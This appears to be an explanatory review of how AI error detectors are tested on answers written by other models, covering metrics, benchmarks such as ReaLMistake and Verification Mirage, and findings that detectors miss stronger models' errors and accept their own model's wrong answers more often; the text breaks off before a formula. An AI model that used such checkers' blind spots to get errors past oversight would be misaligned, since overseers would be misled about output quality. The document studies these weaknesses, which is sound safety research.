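# Evaluating error detectors on data produced by the models under test

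## How is an error detector tested, and on whose errors?

An error detector is a model or program that judges whether an AI system's answer is wrong. Many detectors are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, instructed to check answers. Simpler detectors include classifiers trained on labelled mistakes, formulas based on the probability a model gave to its own words, and probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Papers also call detectors verifiers, critics or judges, and often call a false or unsupported statement a hallucination. Developers can use a detector in a product to hold back or repair bad answers, or in training to reward answers that pass. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add in *ProcessBench* that people will need automatic help to supervise AI systems as those systems approach or exceed human ability.

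Testing a detector requires answers already known to be right or wrong. A model has to write those answers, and models differ in how often they make mistakes and what kinds they make. A detector's score therefore depends partly on which model's mistakes the testers collected. In some tests, the detector checks answers written by its own model.

### From a question to a score

Most tests follow the same procedure, which *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) divides into five stages: building the prompt, generating the answer, labelling it, collecting the detector's score and computing a summary figure. *OpenHalDet* is a benchmark (a standard test set with fixed scoring rules) for 16 detection methods. The model that writes the answer is called the generator. An item consists of one question, one generator's answer and a label for that answer.

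In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) follow one such item in their benchmark, ReaLMistake, from beginning to end. They prompted the generator, OpenAI's GPT-4, to write a maths word problem and its solution. The problem had to be about relative speed on a circular track and include a phrase about a runner, Marla, who completes 32 laps an hour. The solution had to round off to a whole number and include, among other kinds of number, some with two decimal places.

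GPT-4 wrote a problem in which the track is 400 metres long and Marla runs for 2.5 hours, and it worked out that she covers 32 kilometres. The arithmetic is right, but the expert annotator labelled the answer an error because it contained no relative speed, no rounding and no number with two decimal places.

Five detectors then received the prompt and the answer. A later version of GPT-4 flagged the answer for the missing rounding but not for the missing relative speed. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Qwen 1.5 72B and Mixtral 8x7B all accepted the answer, and Claude's explanation stated that the problem did involve relative speed. Meta's Llama 2 70B flagged a mistake that the answer did not contain, and its explanation gave the distance covered in 2.5 hours at 12.8 kilometres an hour as 3.2 kilometres.

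The tally for this item is two errors caught and three missed. Most benchmarks count only the verdict, so Llama 2's nonsense earns the same credit as a sound objection. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scored eleven models on flawed mathematical proofs, once by verdict alone and once with a check on the reasons. The average share of flawed proofs that the models rejected was 12.3 points lower under the stricter count.

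### Counting the verdicts

Suppose a detector judges 100 answers, of which 60 are wrong. The numbers here are invented.

| | Flagged as wrong | Passed as correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | a = 45 | b = 15 | 60 |
| Correct answers | c = 8 | d = 32 | 40 |

The usual measures follow from the four cells:

- Detection rate, the share of wrong answers that the detector flags: a / (a + b) = 45/60 = 75%.
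- False alarm rate, the share of correct answers that it flags: c / (c + d) = 8/40 = 20%.
- Precision, the share of its flags that are right: a / (a + c) = 45/53, or about 85%.
- Balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracy on wrong answers and on correct ones: ½ × [a / (a + b) + d / (c + d)] = ½ × (75% + 80%) = 77.5%.

A detector that flags everything catches every error, so a detection rate means little without a false alarm rate. Measuring false alarms requires correct answers as well as wrong ones. *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark of faulty reasoning about images, contains only wrong answers and so cannot measure false alarms, as the paper acknowledges. The benchmark instead guards against indiscriminate flagging by giving credit only when the detector also names the right type of error.

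Some detectors return a score instead of a verdict, and someone must then choose the threshold above which an answer counts as flagged. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(score of wrong > score of correct) + ½ × P(scores equal).

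If three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two correct ones score 0.5 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. The wrong answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many alarms in use if its threshold is badly set.

Precision is a weak measure for comparing results across generators because it changes with the share of answers that are wrong, even if the detector's detection and false alarm rates stay the same. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had six models answer the same 989 questions from supplied passages. Annotators found unsupported or contradictory statements in 48 of GPT-4's answers and in 510 of those by the small model Llama 2 7B. The detector in the table above, with its 75% detection rate and 20% false alarm rate, would correctly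 flag 36 of GPT-4's answers and wrongly flag about 188, a precision of 16%. On Llama 2 7B's answers, its precision would be 80%.

The same problem affects the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. In ReaLMistake, Llama 2 70B reached an F1 of 69.9 on one set of GPT-4's answers, compared with 48.9 for Claude 3 Opus. But 62.9% of those answers were wrong and Llama 2's precision was 62.4%, so its flags were no more accurate than random ones. Its F1 was high because it flagged most of the answers.

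Papers disagree about which class is "positive". Kamoi and colleagues and OpenHalDet treat a wrong answer as positive, so their "recall" or "true positive rate" is the detection rate. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, and Kong and colleagues treat a correct answer as positive, so their tables report the detection rate as the "true negative rate", and a "false positive" is a missed error. "F1" also has two meanings. Zheng and colleagues use it for the harmonic mean of accuracy on wrong answers and accuracy on correct ones, which Pandit and colleagues rename "Balanced F1" to prevent confusion. From here on, detection rate and false alarm rate have the meanings given above, whatever the original paper calls them.

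### ReaLMistake as an example

ReaLMistake contains 900 answers, 420 by GPT-4-0613 and 480 by Llama 2 70B. They come from three tasks: writing maths problems that meet given requirements, checking whether a passage supports every part of a claim, and deciding whether a factual question is answerable. Kamoi and colleagues chose tasks where people could agree on what counts as an error and GPT-4 still failed more than half the time. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent about 90 hours labelling the answers, with a second annotator verifying each label. To check the labels, three experts judged a sample of 210 items and reached an average F1 of 95.7.

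The benchmark's twelve LLM detectors did much worse. The strongest were usually right when they flagged an answer, but they missed most errors on some tasks. Claude 3 Opus caught between 13% and 39% of the wrong answers in the claim-checking and answerability tasks. Detection rates were about 17 points higher, on average, when detectors were told to "detect errors" than when they were asked whether the answer was valid, although both prompts defined an error in the same way.

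These scores are out of date, because the researchers ran the detectors in February and March 2024 and models have improved a lot since then. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) used another benchmark from that period, BIG-Bench Mistake, in which the detector must find the first wrong step in reasoning written by Google's PaLM 2. GPT-4 found between 17% and 62% of the errors, depending on the task, while OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 found between 64% and 92%.

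Detection is still far from perfect on harder material. On the 888 university-level proofs that Kong and colleagues published in July 2026, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting had a detection rate of 73.3% and a false alarm rate of 21.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 was far more lenient, with rates of 37.9% and 3.6% respectively. ReaLMistake is still useful for its design, particularly its use of both generators as detectors.

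### Natural and injected errors

The errors in ReaLMistake are natural, meaning that models made them while trying to answer correctly. For the answerability task, the researchers had GPT-4 plant false details in many of the questions, but the models' mistakes in answering them were still natural.

An injected error is one that a person, or a model acting on instructions, puts into an answer on purpose. For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". In one example, about which highway gives access to a road in Kentucky, the right answer is U.S. Highway 60 and the planted one is U.S. Highway 70. They produced 30,000 such items, and for each one ChatGPT also chose the more plausible of two candidate falsehoods. Another 5,000 items are ordinary ChatGPT answers that people labelled.

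Injected errors are easy to label, because the instruction to make a mistake supplies the label. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, point out that these labels can be wrong. A model told to make a mistake may fail to make one, and the supposedly correct answer paired with it may contain a natural error that nobody looked for. They also find injected errors easier to detect than natural ones. The phrase "ChatGPT's errors" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to the mistakes ChatGPT tends to make or to the ones it invents on request, and a detector that is good at catching one kind may not be good at catching the other.

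### Who is checking whom

A detector can be the same model as the generator, a relative of it, or unrelated to it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as relatives if they belong to one model family, meaning that they come from one developer and share training data, architecture or ancestry. They are also relatives if one inherits from the other, either through fine-tuning or through training on its outputs. A model can inherit from another company's model, and most developers do not disclose their training data, so "unrelated" usually means that no tie is publicly known.

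All three relations occur in ReaLMistake. When GPT-4-0613 judges an answer by GPT-4-0613, the detector and generator are the same model. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 is a relative of that generator, and Claude 3 Opus is unrelated to it as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. The relation depends on the pair, so GPT-4-0613 counts as unrelated when it judges Llama 2's answers. Even when the detector and generator are the same model, the detector has no memory of writing the answer, which it receives in a fresh prompt that does not say who wrote it. But it shares whatever led the generator to the mistake, such as wrong information about a date, and may accept the mistake for the same reason.

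One way to deal with this is to prevent judges from scoring models in their own family, as *CoEval* (2026) does when it ranks language models by having other models judge them. This suits a ranking of generators but is less useful for testing detectors, because a company may well use one of its own models to check another, and the test should show how well that works.

### Two questions about fairness

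A benchmark that compares detectors on the same model-written errors may be unfair if one detector's own model wrote many of them. That detector may rank lower or higher than it would on other models' errors. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, has this overlap. Among its errors in a paper's assumptions, 257 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 104 from GPT-5, and both models are also among the five detectors it ranks. GPT-5 came first and Gemini last, with widely overlapping margins of error. The ranking alone doesn't show whether Gemini is the weaker checker or did worse because most of the errors were its own.

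The other question is whether one detector works equally well on all the models it will check. Pandit and colleagues report that, on olympiad mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged about 7% of the correct steps in its own solutions and about 15% of those in GPT-5's. Anyone using it to check GPT-5 would therefore get about twice as many false alarms as its results on its own work suggest.

If every detector finds one generator's errors harder by the same amount, the detectors' ranking stays the same, but detection rates measured on easier generators will overstate how well detectors do on that generator. Conversely, a detector may perform evenly across all generators and still gain an undeserved lead over a rival that is weak only on errors from the rival's own model.

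Answering either question requires knowing which model wrote each answer. Every ProcessBench item has a field naming its generator, but this information is not always available. One of the three generators that Chen and colleagues used was a large commercial model that they could not name for legal reasons. The table lists the generators of some well-known benchmarks and the detectors in each original study that were the same model as a generator or from the same family.

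| Benchmark | Who wrote the answers | Items | Errors | Same-model or same-family detectors tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, by Li and colleagues | ChatGPT | 35,000 | Mostly injected | ChatGPT |
| RAGTruth, by Niu and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B, three Llama 2 models | 17,790 | Natural | GPT-4, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B |
| ReaLMistake, by Kamoi and colleagues | GPT-4-0613, Llama 2 70B | 900 | Natural | Both generators, with relatives of each |
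| ProcessBench, by Zheng and colleagues | 12 Qwen and Llama models | 3,400 | Natural | Several Qwen models |
| Hard2Verify, by Pandit and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | 200 | Natural | All three generators |

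## Are a stronger model's errors harder to catch?

The benchmarks in the table above draw their wrong answers from models as far apart in ability as Llama 2 7B and GPT-5. If stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot, the same detector will look worse on their answers than on a weaker model's. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) tested this with 15 models and found that detection rates dropped substantially as the model generating the answers got stronger, while false alarm rates changed little.

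### Fifteen models in both roles

Fourteen of the 15 models were open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral series. They had between 2 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size ("72B" in a name means 72 billion). The other model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The study used a crossed design, in which every model wrote answers and judged answers from all 15.

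The researchers used 2,347 mathematics problems, ranging from school word problems to olympiad questions, and 1,196 college-level knowledge questions. Another 901 questions tested reasoning in ordinary language, mostly about what follows from a short passage. All the questions had known answers, so the researchers could label a response by comparing its final answer with the key.

Each model answered each question 64 times. Its strength as a generator is the share of those answers that were right, averaged over all the questions in an area. The difficulty score of a question is the average share of right answers across the generators:

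d = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n,

where p₁ is the first generator's share of right answers on that question, and so on. A high d therefore means an easy question.

Strong models fail mainly on hard questions, while weak models also fail on easy ones. To keep this difference from skewing the comparison, Zhou and colleagues calculated detection rates only on questions that every generator had got wrong at least once. For each question, they picked one wrong answer per generator at random, so that all generators counted equally, and averaged the results of eight such draws. They measured the acceptance of correct answers the same way, on questions that every generator had got right at least once.

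Detectors accepted most of the correct answers from every model, usually more than 70% and nearly 100% for the strongest generators. The share of wrong answers they caught varied far more. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The general pattern was the same in all three areas and for nearly all the detectors.

Errors in the answer keys could account for some of this. If the key to a question is wrong, every model seems to fail it, so the question always stays in the restricted set. A strong generator will often give the true answer, and the detector will be counted as missing an error when it rightly accepts that answer. A weak generator is more likely to give an answer that really is wrong. The researchers rechecked rejected mathematics answers with other matching programs and two LLMs, which helps with correct answers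 in an unusual format, but those LLMs compared the answers with the same key. Still, wrong keys could explain the whole gap only if they were very common among these questions. If Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of Qwen3-32B's real errors too, three quarters of Qwen3-32B's supposed errors would have to be correct answers to bring the figure down to 17%.

### Strength or family?

In the example, Qwen3-32B is stronger than Llama-3.1-8B, but it also comes from the same developer as the detector, Alibaba. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that detectors tend to accept wrong answers from models in their own family, so we can't attribute the whole 51-point difference to strength.

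The comparison is cleaner when the detector and generator come from different model families. GPT-4o was the only OpenAI model in the study, so none of the other generators was known to share its family. When Zhou and colleagues used it as the detector on fairly easy questions (d between 0.7 and 0.8), its detection rate in all three areas still fell sharply as the generators got stronger. In a separate comparison, it judged answers from Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-72B, and again caught fewer errors overall from the stronger generators. On the language questions, it caught fewer than half of Qwen2.5-72B's errors.

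Another result comes from two generators in the same family. On the 181 mathematics questions in the same difficulty band, Google's Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. This is weaker evidence than the detection rates, because a filter raises accuracy more when there are more errors to remove. Suppose two models are right 65% and 75% of the time, and a detector accepts all their correct answers and catches two thirds of their errors. The accepted answers will be about 85% and 90% correct, so the gap halves even though the detector is equally good on both.

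Pandit and colleagues saw the same pattern with more recent models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all identified errors more easily when Claude, the weakest of the three, had made them.

So the effect of strength remains when the detector and generator come from different companies, although these results do not show how much of the 51 points it explains. Using models from different families may not completely isolate strength. Lu and colleagues found that, even across families, detectors accepted more wrong answers when the detector's and generator's solutions were more alike. If strong models also tend to write similar solutions, some of the apparent effect of strength could come from this similarity. A crossed design allows a statistical model to estimate these influences separately. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports an own-model effect that remains after accounting for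 the detector's leniency and the difficulty of each generator's errors.

### Why coherent mistakes get through

Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak models' errors are easier to catch because these models contradict themselves, whereas strong models make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. In their example, Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The only even prime is 2, so the sum is even if both pick 2 (probability 1/36) or both pick odd primes (25/36). The answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

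Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, including the one where exactly one person picks 2 and the sum is odd. It then added the probabilities of all the cases, got 1, and concluded that an odd sum was impossible. The detector, Qwen2.5-72B, found that the solution had counted an odd case as even, and worked out the right answer.

GPT-4o's solution omitted the case where both people pick 2. It stated that both numbers had to be odd and, with no further errors, calculated an answer of 25/36. The detector, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted the solution and repeated the false premise in its explanation. It was able to solve this problem, since it had done so when checking Llama's answer. Neither generator belongs to the detector's model family, so a shared family does not explain the difference.

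One example can't show how common this is, so the researchers also had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for surface-level errors: contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. They compared how often each generator made such errors, and they offer this analysis as support for their explanation.

This method is somewhat circular because GPT-4.1-mini is itself acting as a detector. If a strong model's contradictions are subtler, GPT-4.1-mini may miss them, making the strong model's errors look more coherent than they are. A more direct test would compare detection rates for contradictory and coherent errors from the same generator. If coherence makes errors harder to catch, detectors should miss more of the coherent ones, and much of the difference between generators should disappear when the mix of errors is the same.

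Another possible explanation is that detectors don't solve the problem themselves when a solution looks convincing. Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt that required Qwen2.5-72B to solve each mathematics problem before judging the answer. Detection rates still fell as the generators got stronger, both with this prompt and with one asking for a step-by-step check. A lack of independent solving therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The detector may make the same mistake in its own solution, or it may solve the problem correctly but fail to use that solution when judging the answer.

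A model that can solve a problem may still be poor at judging answers to it. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks. In the study of 15 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracy as detectors differed by about 10 points.

### Hard questions cause a different problem

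Zhou and colleagues divided the questions into four groups by difficulty and found no clear trend in detection rates, but the false alarm rate rose as the questions got harder.

Their explanation is that detectors often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are judging. On a hard question, the detector is more likely to get its own answer wrong and then reject a correct response because the two differ. In one problem, two people each have a bag of five differently coloured balls. One moves a random ball to the other's bag, and the other then moves a random ball back. Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered that the bags end up with the same contents with probability 1/3. GPT-4o, as the detector, calculated 1/5 and marked the answer wrong.

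This tendency can push a detector's balanced accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. For example, if a question has three options and a detector always picks the same wrong one, it rejects every correct answer. If the generator's wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, the detector accepts the half that match its own choice and flags the other half. Its balanced accuracy is then ½ × (0% + 50%) = 25%. The researchers saw below-chance scores on the hardest language questions, some of which had only three options.

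The researchers also tested two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before giving a verdict: Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their "thinking" mode. Unlike the ordinary models, both caught more errors on easier questions, and they also raised fewer false alarms there. They still caught fewer errors when the generator was stronger. The researchers describe the heatmap of detection rates for these two as going from red to white with stronger generators, rather than from red to blue as it did for the ordinary models, which suggests a shallower fall. In mathematics tests, Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that doesn't use this mode, showed the same trends as the main study.

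Later work is mixed on how readily detectors accept correct answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, 60–65% of the three best judges' mistakes were accepting wrong answers. On competition mathematics, the correct solutions they rejected included some with uncommon notation or unusual derivations. But *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that models checking proofs more often rejected sound proofs than accepted flawed ones. This is partly because the test had 247 sound proofs and only 53 with an injected error. Even so, DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 sound proofs, so the low false alarm rates that Zhou and colleagues found do not hold for every kind of material. The test is less relevant to generator strength because its errors were planted in a simple way, not made by a strong model.

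### What a weak generator does to a benchmark

A benchmark built from a weak generator can exaggerate both detection rates and the differences between detectors. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as detectors and found that the gap between their detection rates narrowed as the generator got stronger.

The following table uses invented numbers to show what this does to a benchmark.

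| Errors caught out of 100 | Strong detector | Weak detector | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a weak generator | 80 | 55 | 25 |
| Written by a strong generator | 35 | 28 | 7 |
| Half from each generator | 57.5 | 41.5 | 16 |

On the weak generator's answers (first row), the strong detector misses 20 errors in 100 and the weak detector misses 45, so switching to the strong detector removes more than half of the missed errors. On the strong generator's answers, they miss 65 and 72, and the same switch removes about a tenth. The first row alone would therefore overstate the benefit of switching detectors for the strong generator, and an average over both generators would not accurately describe either one.

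The gap between detectors narrows partly because two detection rates close to zero can't be far apart. The narrowing still matters when deciding whether a more expensive detector is worth the money. On language questions answered by Qwen2.5-72B, the smaller detector even caught more errors than GPT-4o, though both caught fewer than half. GPT-4o kept a slight lead in balanced accuracy because it accepted more of the correct answers.

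An ordinary benchmark may exaggerate detectors' performance more than this study implies. The researchers compared generators on questions that all of them sometimes got wrong, but a benchmark that collects a weak model's errors will include many on questions that a strong model never fails. The two reasoning detectors caught errors more easily on easy questions. Such a benchmark would therefore overstate how well these detectors catch a strong model's errors, both because a weaker model made the errors and because many of the questions are easier.

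A strong generator can pass fewer bad answers to the user than a weak one, even when the detector catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose the weak generator is wrong half the time and the strong one a tenth of the time, and the detector catches 68% and 17% of their errors, as Qwen2.5-72B did with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. Out of 100 answers from each, 16 errors get through from the weak generator and about 8 from the strong one. But the detector helps less with the strong generator. If it raises no false alarms, it cuts the share of errors among accepted answers from 50% to 24% for the weak generator, but only from 10% to a little over 8% for the strong one.

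Checking each answer several times may not help much either. If every error has an even chance of slipping past each of four independent checks, one in 16 gets through. If the detector always catches half of the errors and always misses the other half, the average detection rate is the same, but half of the errors get through however often it checks. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models repeated checking mathematically, giving each error its own probability of being accepted. The paper adopts Zhou and colleagues' idea that stronger generators produce more of the errors that a detector nearly always misses. It concludes that developers should estimate the acceptance probabilities from the generator's own errors, because invented errors or another model's mistakes may contain too few of the ones that get through every time.

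## Does a detector miss more of its own model's errors?

A model that checks its own answers may miss errors because of the same gaps in knowledge that caused them. Detection rates alone can't confirm this, because they also depend on how lenient the detector is and how hard the generator's errors are to spot. The own-model effect is the extra chance, after allowing for both, that a detector accepts a wrong answer because its own model wrote it. The own-family effect is the equivalent for answers written by other models in the detector's family.

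### Why a raw comparison misleads

In the olympiad mathematics tests by Pandit and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both had their lowest detection rates on Gemini's solutions. Gemini's low rate on its own solutions may therefore be due to its errors being the hardest to spot, rather than to an own-model effect.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem in more detail. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 wrote programs for 116 competition problems. Each model then reviewed both sets without running the programs, and returned either the original or a corrected version of each program. The table shows how many of the failing programs each reviewer repaired.

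| Reviewer | Claude's 10 failing programs | Codex's 33 failing programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 (30%) | 26 (79%) |
| Codex | 3 (30%) | 21 (64%) |

Claude's few failures may simply have been hard for both reviewers, which would explain both rows. Taken alone, the first row suggests that Claude has a severe blind spot for its own mistakes, and the second suggests that Codex repairs its own mistakes better than it repairs Claude's.

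Comparing the reviewers on the same programs removes this problem, but the reviewers may also differ in skill. Claude repaired more of Codex's programs than Codex did, either because it hadn't written them or because it is the better reviewer. To find an own-model effect, we have to compare all four cells. Claude's lead over Codex was 15 points on Codex's programs and zero on Claude's own. An own-model effect would produce this pattern, but one column has only ten programs, so a single extra repair would change that column's result by 10 points.

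Even if a detector misses more of its own model's errors, an outside reviewer isn't always better. Codex broke 13 of Claude's 106 working programs, and Claude's pass rate fell from 91.4% to 82.8% after Codex's review. When Claude reviewed its own programs, the pass rate did not change.

### Six models judging one another's mistakes

The most direct evidence comes from *Verification Mirage*, which tested six vision-language models on questions about medical images from five datasets. Three of the models were general-purpose (Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Phi-4-Multimodal) and three were medical (MedGemma-1.5-4B, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B).

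The researchers labelled the answers with a language model that compared each one with the dataset's reference answer. An expert agreed with 98 of 100 sampled labels. The researchers then had all six models judge each wrong answer in a fresh prompt that did not identify which model had produced it. This gave 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers.

They analysed the judgments with a mixed-effects logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates several influences on a yes-or-no outcome at once. With "detector" in place of the paper's "verifier", and "own" in place of "self", the formula is:

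accept ~ detector + generator + dataset + detector:own + (1 | question) + (1 | input) + (1 | question:detector)

The detector term measures how readily each detector accepts wrong answers in general. The generator term measures how readily detectors accept each generator's errors, and the dataset term allows for differences between the five datasets. The terms in brackets allow for some questions and inputs being harder than others, and for some questions being hard for a particular detector regardless of which model answered them. "Own" equals 1 when the detector and generator are the same model and 0 otherwise, and the detector:own term gives a separate own-model effect for each detector.

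The result is an odds ratio. The odds of acceptance are the probability that the detector accepts an answer divided by the probability that it rejects the answer. An odds ratio of 2 means that these odds double when the detector's own model wrote the answer, and a ratio of 1 means that they stay the same.

| Detector | Own-model odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37 to 9.87 |
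| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68 to 6.19 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63 to 5.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81 to 3.58 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11 to 2.67 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06 to 2.62 |

If a detector has a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from another model, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it has a 70% chance of accepting that answer from its own model, and a ratio of 8.53 means it has a 90% chance. The difference in percentage points is smaller when the detector already accepts nearly everything.

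All six effects are well above chance. The estimates for Gemma and MedGemma may be slightly too low, because both models come from Google and each one's comparison group includes the other. An own-family effect, if it exists, would make the own-model effect look smaller.

A follow-up test used 1,200 answers, half of them correct, to check whether detectors also favour their own models' correct answers. After adjustment for differences between detectors, generators and datasets, detectors accepted their own models' wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, on average. For correct answers, the difference was 10.5 points. So detectors tend to have both a lower detection rate and a lower false alarm rate when they judge their own models.

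The paper concludes that the preference is stronger for errors, by an average of 7.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). But much of this difference comes from Gemma, where it was 26 points. The other five models average about 3 points, and for Phi and MedGemma the preference was slightly stronger for correct answers. The evidence for an own-model effect on errors is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the effect is specific to errors.

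### Repeating the mistake

A detector may miss more of its own model's errors because it makes the same mistakes again. To test this, the researchers had each model answer the questions again without seeing its original answer. For 79.0% of the wrong answers, the new answer was the same as the old error or compatible with it. In a stricter count of 1,503 wrong answers, the model repeated the error in 75.7% and found the correct answer in 8.3%. The rest were different errors or unclear.

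The models also missed more of their own errors when the researchers used this second attempt as the check and accepted an answer if it matched the new one. Depending on the dataset, this check accepted 83% to 95% of the models' own wrong answers, compared with 68% to 76% when the models judged the answers directly. The models couldn't see the original answer during the second attempt, so they couldn't favour it because of who wrote it. These results therefore point to shared mistakes more than to favouritism.

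However, they don't settle the question, because a model might repeat an error when answering and still accept it for some other reason when judging. Shared mistakes can explain the own-model effect only if a model repeats its own errors more often than other models make them, so it would also help to know how often the other five models make the same mistake on these questions. The paper states that it does not identify the mechanism.

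The models could detect some of the errors with a different method. MirageCheck, which the paper proposes, rechecks an accepted answer in several stages. The model answers the question again from scratch, and if the two answers differ, it writes a narrow question about the visual detail that would decide between them. A new copy of the model describes that detail without seeing either answer, and another call decides which answer the description supports. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, this reduced the acceptance rate for wrong answers to 39.5%, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method. So the models could sometimes see evidence against an answer they had accepted, although their balanced accuracy was still only 61.2%.

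Another study of medical images, *PROVE* (2026), tested four models and reports that each was worst at detecting errors in its own answers. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain this, because all four detectors should then have done worst on the same model's answers. The study's headline comparison, an AUROC of 0.821 for checking by another model and 0.726 for self-checking, is less useful here because GPT-5.4, the best detector of the four, did all the checking in the first case. When GPT-5.4 checked its own answers, its AUROC was still 0.801.

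The size of the effect may differ outside medicine. In a smaller comparison in *Verification Mirage*, five models accepted their own errors 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones. The models in the main experiment were also small, with up to about 8 billion parameters.

### Families and similar solutions

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek series on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. They averaged each detector's results separately for its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from other families.

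They compared these averages using "verifier gain", which is the share of the detector's accepted answers that are right minus the generator's accuracy. If a generator is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the detector accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. The gain is the improvement in accuracy a developer could expect from asking the generator for new answers until the detector accepts one. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. The pattern was clearest for the Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models, which gained almost nothing from checking themselves.

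This may be partly because these models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The errors that remain after this checking are likely to be ones the model can't easily find.

More accurate models also accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their relatives, but slightly fewer from other families. This could be an own-model effect, or it could arise because the averages don't adjust for how hard each generator's errors are to catch. When a model judges itself, a stronger detector is also a stronger generator, and stronger generators' errors are harder to catch. The same problem affects the finding that post-training (the later training that turns a text predictor into a problem solver) makes Qwen models accept more of their own errors, because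 post-training also makes them better at answering.

Lu and colleagues tested the link between similar solutions and missed errors by converting each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculating how closely two models' solutions to the same problems matched. The link held within model families as well as across them. But the measure covers the whole solution, so it can't distinguish models that make the same mistake from models that merely write alike.

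The family categories are imprecise too. DeepSeek's R1 models at the sizes in this study are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs, so some pairs the study counts as cross-family are related by this report's definition. This would make the difference between same-family and cross-family pairs look smaller than it is.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

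Models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

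On the second leaderboard, with other measured characteristics held constant, two models agreed on errors 6.6 points more often if they came from the same company and 7.6 points more often if they shared a base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong option in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although no public information connects them.

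The overlap may be even greater in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If nearly every model makes the same error, a detector may miss it just as often in other models' answers as in its own. The own-model effect would then be small, and using a different model as the detector would help little.

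Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculated how much a different model helps. They had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims and measured how often both accepted a false one. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is:

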